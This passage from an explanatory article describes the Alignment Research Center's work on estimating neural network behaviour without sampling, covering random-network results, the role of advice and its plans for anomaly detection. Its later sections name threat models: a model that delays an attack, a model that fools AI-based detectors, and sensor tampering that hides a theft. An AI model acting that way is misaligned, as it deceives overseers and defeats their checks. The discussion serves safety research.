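2. On average over random contexts, its squared error is no more than sampling would give in that time:

   E_c[(G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(*M*(*c*, *x*))].

3. G is mechanistic.

If ε is 0.01, for example, G can take as long as 10,000 runs of the network. If the outputs are 0 and 1 equally often, their variance is 1/4, so the permitted squared error is 0.000025 and a typical error is 0.005.

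The context *c* prevents π from just containing the answer, as it could have in ARC's first attempt at the principle, which had no *c*. With many possible contexts, π doesn't have room for an answer to each, so it has to contain something that helps with all of them.

ARC believes the principle because it thinks anything sampling can detect must have a cause. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits will output 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49 per cent of the time. The difference may arise because different gates reuse the same inputs, in which case π can include this fact and G can use it to correct its estimate. Or it may be that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for that figure, but once π specifies the ten bits, G can check every combination.

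Under this approach, an explanation is whatever lets G make good estimates. Hilton prefers this to ARC's earlier attempts to measure explanations in bits of surprise, because it was never clear why an explanation had to meet those standards. The third condition remains informal, however, because ARC still cannot define "mechanistic".

Matching sampling is also a low standard for rare events. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that a guess of zero is very accurate in absolute terms. For an event with a probability of one in a million, that guess has a squared error of 10⁻¹², while sampling 10,000 cases has an expected squared error of about 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times larger. An estimator that ignored the danger would therefore match sampling at that budget. ARC is relying on the further hope that an estimator which matches sampling on every network will do far better on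 highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

### What it would cost to find the advice

The principle as stated is only that π exists. In a second version, which ARC calls "train and explain", every training algorithm should have a corresponding explaining algorithm that finds π in at most about the same time. It works by tracking the training run, including its random choices. If it took as long as training, a model with an explanation would cost a developer twice as much as one without, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

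An explanation may have to include how the model was selected. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high purely by luck. Nothing about the structure of those weights explains the high average. An explaining algorithm with access to the training process can record in π that the weights are unusual, but G has no quick way to check this and must use the claim without verifying it.

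ARC accepts such advice without requiring G to check it, because its guarantee would cover the whole procedure that produces π. Checking the advice would multiply G's running time by roughly the number of weights in the network. But accepting unchecked advice weakens Christiano's 2022 assurance that an explanation could come from any source because a program would check it. If nobody can check π, the overseer has to trust the procedure that produced it.

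### Networks that ARC can analyse

ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights, which contain no learned structure and so need no advice. The first problem it solved was estimating how often all *k* neurons in a single random layer switch on together. Each neuron has a direction and switches on if the input points less than 90 degrees away from it. If the directions were exactly perpendicular, the answer would be 1/2ᵏ, but random directions are not quite perpendicular. ARC's algorithm adds one neuron at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the region where all the neurons so far are on. ARC reports that the algorithm is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice. The same approach works for some random logic problems and certain random matrices.

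The most advanced result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that takes the weights of a particular random network and estimates its average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them. The algorithm uses cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022. (The lead author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who worked on the language models.)

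The method suits wide random networks because each neuron sums many small, nearly unrelated contributions. Its values therefore nearly follow a bell curve, and the algorithm can drop the higher cumulants with little loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues conjecture that if the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order *K*, the squared error is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers and *n* is the width. With *K* = 3 and a width of 256, (*L*/*n*)ᴷ is about 1/260,000 for four layers and 1/64 for 64 layers, so the conjectured bound is much looser for deeper networks.

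For a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the best version of the algorithm is provably faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions (the nonlinear step each neuron applies). In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of width 256 and a more common activation function, the algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of over 100. Their advantage grew as the event in question became rarer, which matters because catastrophes are rare. The estimates also replaced samples in training one network to imitate another, though the imitated network was itself random.

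The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, which runs online competitions. Entrants try to improve on these algorithms for random networks. ARC has announced a warm-up round but doesn't appear to have published any results.

Training makes the problem much harder, even when it affects only one layer. ARC has studied networks with a very wide random hidden layer, followed by a single output neuron with trained weights. Dropping the higher cumulants is no longer safe, because effects that were negligible in a random network can dominate a trained one. For example, ten thousand effects of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but training could produce weights that make all the signs agree, and the total would then be 100.

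In this case ARC does use advice. The network's output before its final step is approximately a polynomial in the inputs, and the advice, π, lists the coefficients. ARC believes an explaining algorithm could learn these while gradient descent trains the output weights. G then has to sum an infinite series built from the coefficients, and in 2025 ARC could do this only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

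| Network | What is trained | Advice needed | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random layer | Nothing | None | Algorithm competes with sampling |
| Several wide random layers | Nothing | None | Proof for polynomial activations; experiments at width 256 |
| Wide random layer and one output | Output weights | Polynomial coefficients | Partly solved in 2025 |
| Transformer language model | Everything | Unknown | No method that matches the best sampling |

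A language model differs from all the solved cases in several ways. Training shapes every layer, the inputs are text instead of random numbers, and the model feeds its own output back in as it writes. The networks of width 256 had about 330,000 weights, compared with trillions in the largest models. ARC expects even random networks that reuse the same weights at every step to be much harder than its multilayer ones, because they can carry out arbitrary programs. It thinks solving that case might be major progress towards the general principle. Hilton said in 2025 that ARC had not shown the principle to hold for realistic transformers. Christiano said in 2026 that he could measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but had no way to predict the rate from how the model works.

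Researchers may learn something from simpler trained networks first. When Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025, ARC was trying to explain small networks that find the second-largest number in a list. He wrote that an explanation of one such task would impress him, but he would be far more hopeful about a single method that worked on several networks doing different tasks. The results on random networks don't meet that test, because those networks haven't learned any task.

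### Anomaly detection in ARC's 2026 plans

In ARC's 2026 overview, Michael Winer lists five ingredients for aligning a powerful AI: mechanistic estimators, a way to turn structure into advice, a way to handle real data, a definition of what the AI should be aligned to, and mechanistic anomaly detection. He marks only the last as optional. It still lacks a well-defined conjecture, and work on it has mostly been set aside for now.

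ARC's main plan doesn't need mechanistic anomaly detection for some dangers. Developers would estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. This could catch a model that was waiting to attack until 2032, provided that a detector could recognise the attack as a catastrophe. ARC imagines building this detector from several existing AI models that investigate each output together, but acknowledges that a smarter model could fool them.

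Sensor tampering is a failure of this kind. If a model can make a theft look like a safe diamond, the detector will rarely report a catastrophe, and even a perfect estimate of how often it does will be reassuringly low. ARC believes its research can address this too, but better estimation alone wouldn't. Either someone has to define a catastrophe in a way that tampering can't get around, or the overseer needs to know whether the diamond appears safe for the usual reason.

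In 2022, ARC expected using explanations to be easier than finding them. By 2026, it had a measurable goal and some proofs for estimation, but no algorithm for turning an explanation of a trained network into an alarm. Christiano, now ARC's executive director, still expects explanations to help developers define better loss functions, which would depend on what causes a good result as well as on the result itself. He has spent little time on this recently because he thinks finding explanations will probably be the bottleneck.

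He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to automatically and efficiently find explanations of models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about the models' behaviour that sampling cannot answer. Matolcsi thinks the ambitious plan has roughly zero chance of working, while admitting that this might sound overconfident. Christiano thinks the current plan is specific enough to be proved wrong and that, if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
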